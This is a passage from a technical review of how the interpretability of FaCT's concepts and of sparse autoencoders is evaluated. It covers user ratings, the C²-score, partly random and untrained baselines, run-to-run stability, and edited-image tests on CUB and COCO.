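The evidence that heatmaps help is weaker. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report an average gain of about 0.5 points for early-layer concepts that had averaged 2.5 or lower without heatmaps. Concepts chosen for their low ratings are likely to score higher with a second group whatever that group sees, because of regression to the mean. With 38 people in ten groups, each version had only about four ratings. If a concept would average 3 among many people, but four of them happen to give it 2, 2, 3 and 3, its average of 2.5 puts it among the low-rated concepts. Four other people would probably average about 3, an apparent gain of 0.5 even if the heatmaps made no difference.

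Some of the gain is probably real. The late-layer concepts went through the same selection and gained less, although the low-rated concepts in the two layers may differ in other ways. Early-layer concepts also plausibly need a heatmap more. One of them responds to upward-facing curves, which would be hard to spot as what ten different photographs have in common, and its rating rose by 2.5 points with heatmaps. But it is one of four examples chosen because they gained the most. Using half of the ratings to choose the low-rated concepts and the other half to measure the change would remove most of the bias.

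The ratings also measure only plausibility, meaning how clear a concept seemed to participants. They do not show whether a participant's idea of the concept would correctly predict which new photographs activate it.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used the same ratings to check the C²-score. For each participant, they calculated the rank correlation between the ratings and the scores of the late-layer concepts that person saw. It was positive for all 38 participants, above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20. Each person rated only about 20 late-layer FaCT concepts, so a single correlation of 0.4 is weak evidence, but 38 positive results are unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison did not cover early-layer concepts, for which DINOv2 may be less suitable. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a study designed for the C²-score could reveal more.

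The researchers also tried naming concepts automatically with CLIP-Dissect, which chooses the English word whose CLIP similarity scores across a set of images best match the concept's activations. For the basketball photograph that FaCT misclassified as volleyball, CLIP-Dissect named two of the shared concepts "balls" and "jerseys", much as the researchers had. But it named the concept for a person in a sports shirt "rugby" and the one for limbs "flexible", even though the researchers picked the best of three suggestions for each concept. A user who saw only these words could easily misunderstand the explanation.

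Some of FaCT's concepts had low ratings even with heatmaps. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say that a faithful explanation need not be interpretable, and that nobody knows whether a model without hard-to-interpret concepts could be as accurate. The first FaCT sum could at least show how much these concepts contribute to the output. If the concepts that people understand supply 40% of a school bus logit, the contributions still add up to the full logit, but the user can understand less than half of it.

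### Dictionaries that are partly random

A concept can be consistent and easy to name even if the network doesn't use it. Nobody knows the true concepts of a trained network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these vectors, each with a dictionary of the right size and about the right number of active concepts.

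When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK, the kind that FaCT uses, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3), although they explained about two-thirds of the variance in the data. In a more realistic version, where some directions were thousands of times more common than others, TopK recovered 43%. The other three kinds recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common directions, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

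So a good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary contains the true concepts. TopK's results are encouraging for FaCT, but they suggest that a dictionary may contain the common patterns in photographs and miss many rare ones. The artificial concepts occurred independently, but real ones such as wheels and windows tend to appear together, which could make them harder to separate.

For a real network, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones. In one version, the dictionary vectors kept their random starting values and training changed only the encoder. In another, the dictionary vectors could change, but their cosine with their starting values had to stay at 0.8 or more. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which texts activated each concept.

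A language model tested interpretability by describing a concept from texts that activated it, then using the description to guess which of 100 other texts also activated it. Random guessing would be right half the time. The fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and the best partly random one 0.87. The table gives three other measures for BatchTopK autoencoders. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single concept, for instance to recognise the topic of a news story. Editing measures whether changing concepts can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

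| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Dictionary kept near random values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Dictionary fixed at random values | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random autoencoders match the trained ones, and that the usual measures therefore cannot show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful concepts. "Match" is a strong word for these results, because the main comparison uses the best random version for each measure, and no single version is close on all of them. In their significance tests over three models or layers, the trained autoencoders explained more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

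The version kept near its random values can also still learn a lot. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A cosine of 0.6 is large in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the variance explained from 0.785 to 0.691. The probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637.

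The distinction between encoder and dictionary matters for FaCT because a concept's heatmap depends on its encoder weights, not its dictionary vector. In the version that scored nearly as well as the trained one on interpretability, the encoder was free to learn, so the result shows that people could clearly describe when a concept responds even if what it passes on is partly arbitrary. Similarly, a FaCT concept with a convincing wheel heatmap might pass on something other than "wheel".

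A random encoder scored much lower on interpretability, but about 30% of its concepts still scored above 0.7. A few persuasive examples are therefore poor evidence that a dictionary is good.

Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random TopK autoencoders were competitive on Gemma too, and inferred that TopK succeeded on artificial data because the set-up was simplified. The scores alone do not support this inference. If the measures do not detect whether an autoencoder found the true concepts, similar scores do not show that TopK missed them.

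### Whether another run finds the same concepts

If a dictionary reflects structure in the activations, a second training run should find much the same concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained dictionaries of equal size that kept 8, 16 or 32 concepts per position. They compared the dictionaries in pairs using a stability score, which matches the vectors of two dictionaries and averages the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. The score was 0.76 for the second block of a DenseNet-121 and 0.70 for the fourth. They compare these scores with the 0.5 that earlier work reported for TopK autoencoders trained from different random starting values, on other networks and data.

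These figures suggest that many concepts recur, but with an average of 0.70, many others may not. Two equally accurate FaCT models could therefore explain the same photograph differently, even though the contributions in each explanation add up exactly. If FaCT's runs began from the same values, part of their similarity could also come from that shared start. Korznikov and colleagues found that after a tenth of one autoencoder's training, its dictionary vectors still had cosines of around 0.8 with their random starting values. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that FaCT could use newer autoencoders designed to be more stable.

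### Concepts from untrained networks

A dictionary may describe a network's activations well but capture something the network did not learn in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. This applies to autoencoders the randomisation test that others had used on saliency maps.

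In the largest model, descriptions of the concepts were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained model. In the smallest models, they were less accurate for the random copies. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model new random numbers each time a word occurred, even if the word had occurred before. The descriptions then did little better than chance.

Most concepts in the random copies responded to one word or a few, while concepts in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract ideas. The accuracy of the descriptions did not reflect this difference, perhaps because a description like "responds to the word Tuesday" is easy to get right.

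Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve, or even strengthen, a sparse structure that the input already has. Something similar could happen with photographs, because an untrained network would pass on much of an image's colour and many of its edges. A dictionary might therefore find a concept for yellow in an untrained network. FaCT's early layers contain simple concepts like this, including red dots, green backgrounds and curves. Training may have had more influence on how much such a concept contributes to a logit, as with yellow and the school bus logit, than on whether the concept exists.

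Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) obtained a partly different result with *SAEBench*, a set of tests for autoencoders. They trained TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-1B and of an untrained version of the same model. The descriptions were only slightly more accurate for the trained model, which broadly agrees with Heap and colleagues. But the trained model's concepts did much better in probing and in a second test. That test starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, removes the concepts related to gender, and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession.

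Part of this gap comes from the language models rather than the autoencoders. A classifier given the full activations was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the untrained one, so the trained model's activations contained more information about the classes. The untrained model scored higher in another test, which measures whether removing one class's concepts affects only that class. Karvonen and colleagues caution against concluding much from this, because the untrained model's classifiers were less accurate even before any concepts were removed.

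Together, the two studies suggest that whether a network has learned anything has little effect on how easily someone can describe its concepts, but more effect on how well those concepts separate meaningful categories. The C²-score and the user ratings are closer to measuring how easily a concept can be described.

### Tests on images

All of these comparisons used language models. For images, Korznikov and colleagues only inspected examples. They looked at ImageNet photographs that activated rare concepts at different strengths, in both trained and random autoencoders for four layers of CLIP. In two of the layers, some trained concepts were clearer than the random concepts, but in the other two, many trained concepts were ambiguous.

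In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the vectors that CLIP and DINOv2 produce for whole images, using bird photographs from the CUB dataset and everyday scenes from COCO. They asked which tests could distinguish a trained autoencoder for CLIP from an untrained one and from random activations.

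One test looks for the concepts that best match each label in the dataset, such as a striped belly. It allows up to three concepts per label, because an autoencoder may split a striped belly into a concept for stripes and another for bellies. Another test uses pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image generator changed a bird's belly from plain to striped, for instance, or removed an umbrella from a street scene, and Klotz and colleagues checked the results. With $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ for the average change in the concepts matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ for those matched to the removed one, the score is

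$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Each concept counts only as on or off. If the edit turns on the stripe concepts in 60 of 100 pairs and turns off the plain-belly concepts in 50, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

Both tests clearly separated the trained autoencoders from the untrained one, whose score on the edited images was close to zero. The monosemanticity score, a popular alternative, measures how similar the images that activate a concept are to each other. It barely separated the trained autoencoders from the untrained one.

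This is a reason for caution about the C²-score, which also averages similarities between images in proportion to the concept's activation. The C²-score differs in focusing on the highlighted pixels, and the large gap between FaCT's concepts and single channels shows that it responds to the choice of concepts. But its baseline is a random heatmap, which is much easier to beat than an untrained dictionary. Recalculating the C²-score with random weights in FaCT's encoder would show how much of the 0.37 depends on training the dictionary.

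The edited birds would suit FaCT particularly well because it already has models for CUB. If an edit adds stripes to a belly, a concept for striped bellies should switch on and its heatmap should cover the belly. The autoencoders tested by Klotz and colleagues could only show whether the concept switches on, because these autoencoders represent each image with a single vector.

Klotz and colleagues also found that the match with the labels can overstate the quality of larger dictionaries. For TopK autoencoders on the bird photographs, this match improved up to 2,048 concepts, but the score on the edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 concepts and recommend moderate sizes. FaCT's ImageNet dictionaries have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, but the sizes are not directly comparable because FaCT's dictionaries have to describe every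 position in photographs of 1,000 classes, which may require many more concepts.
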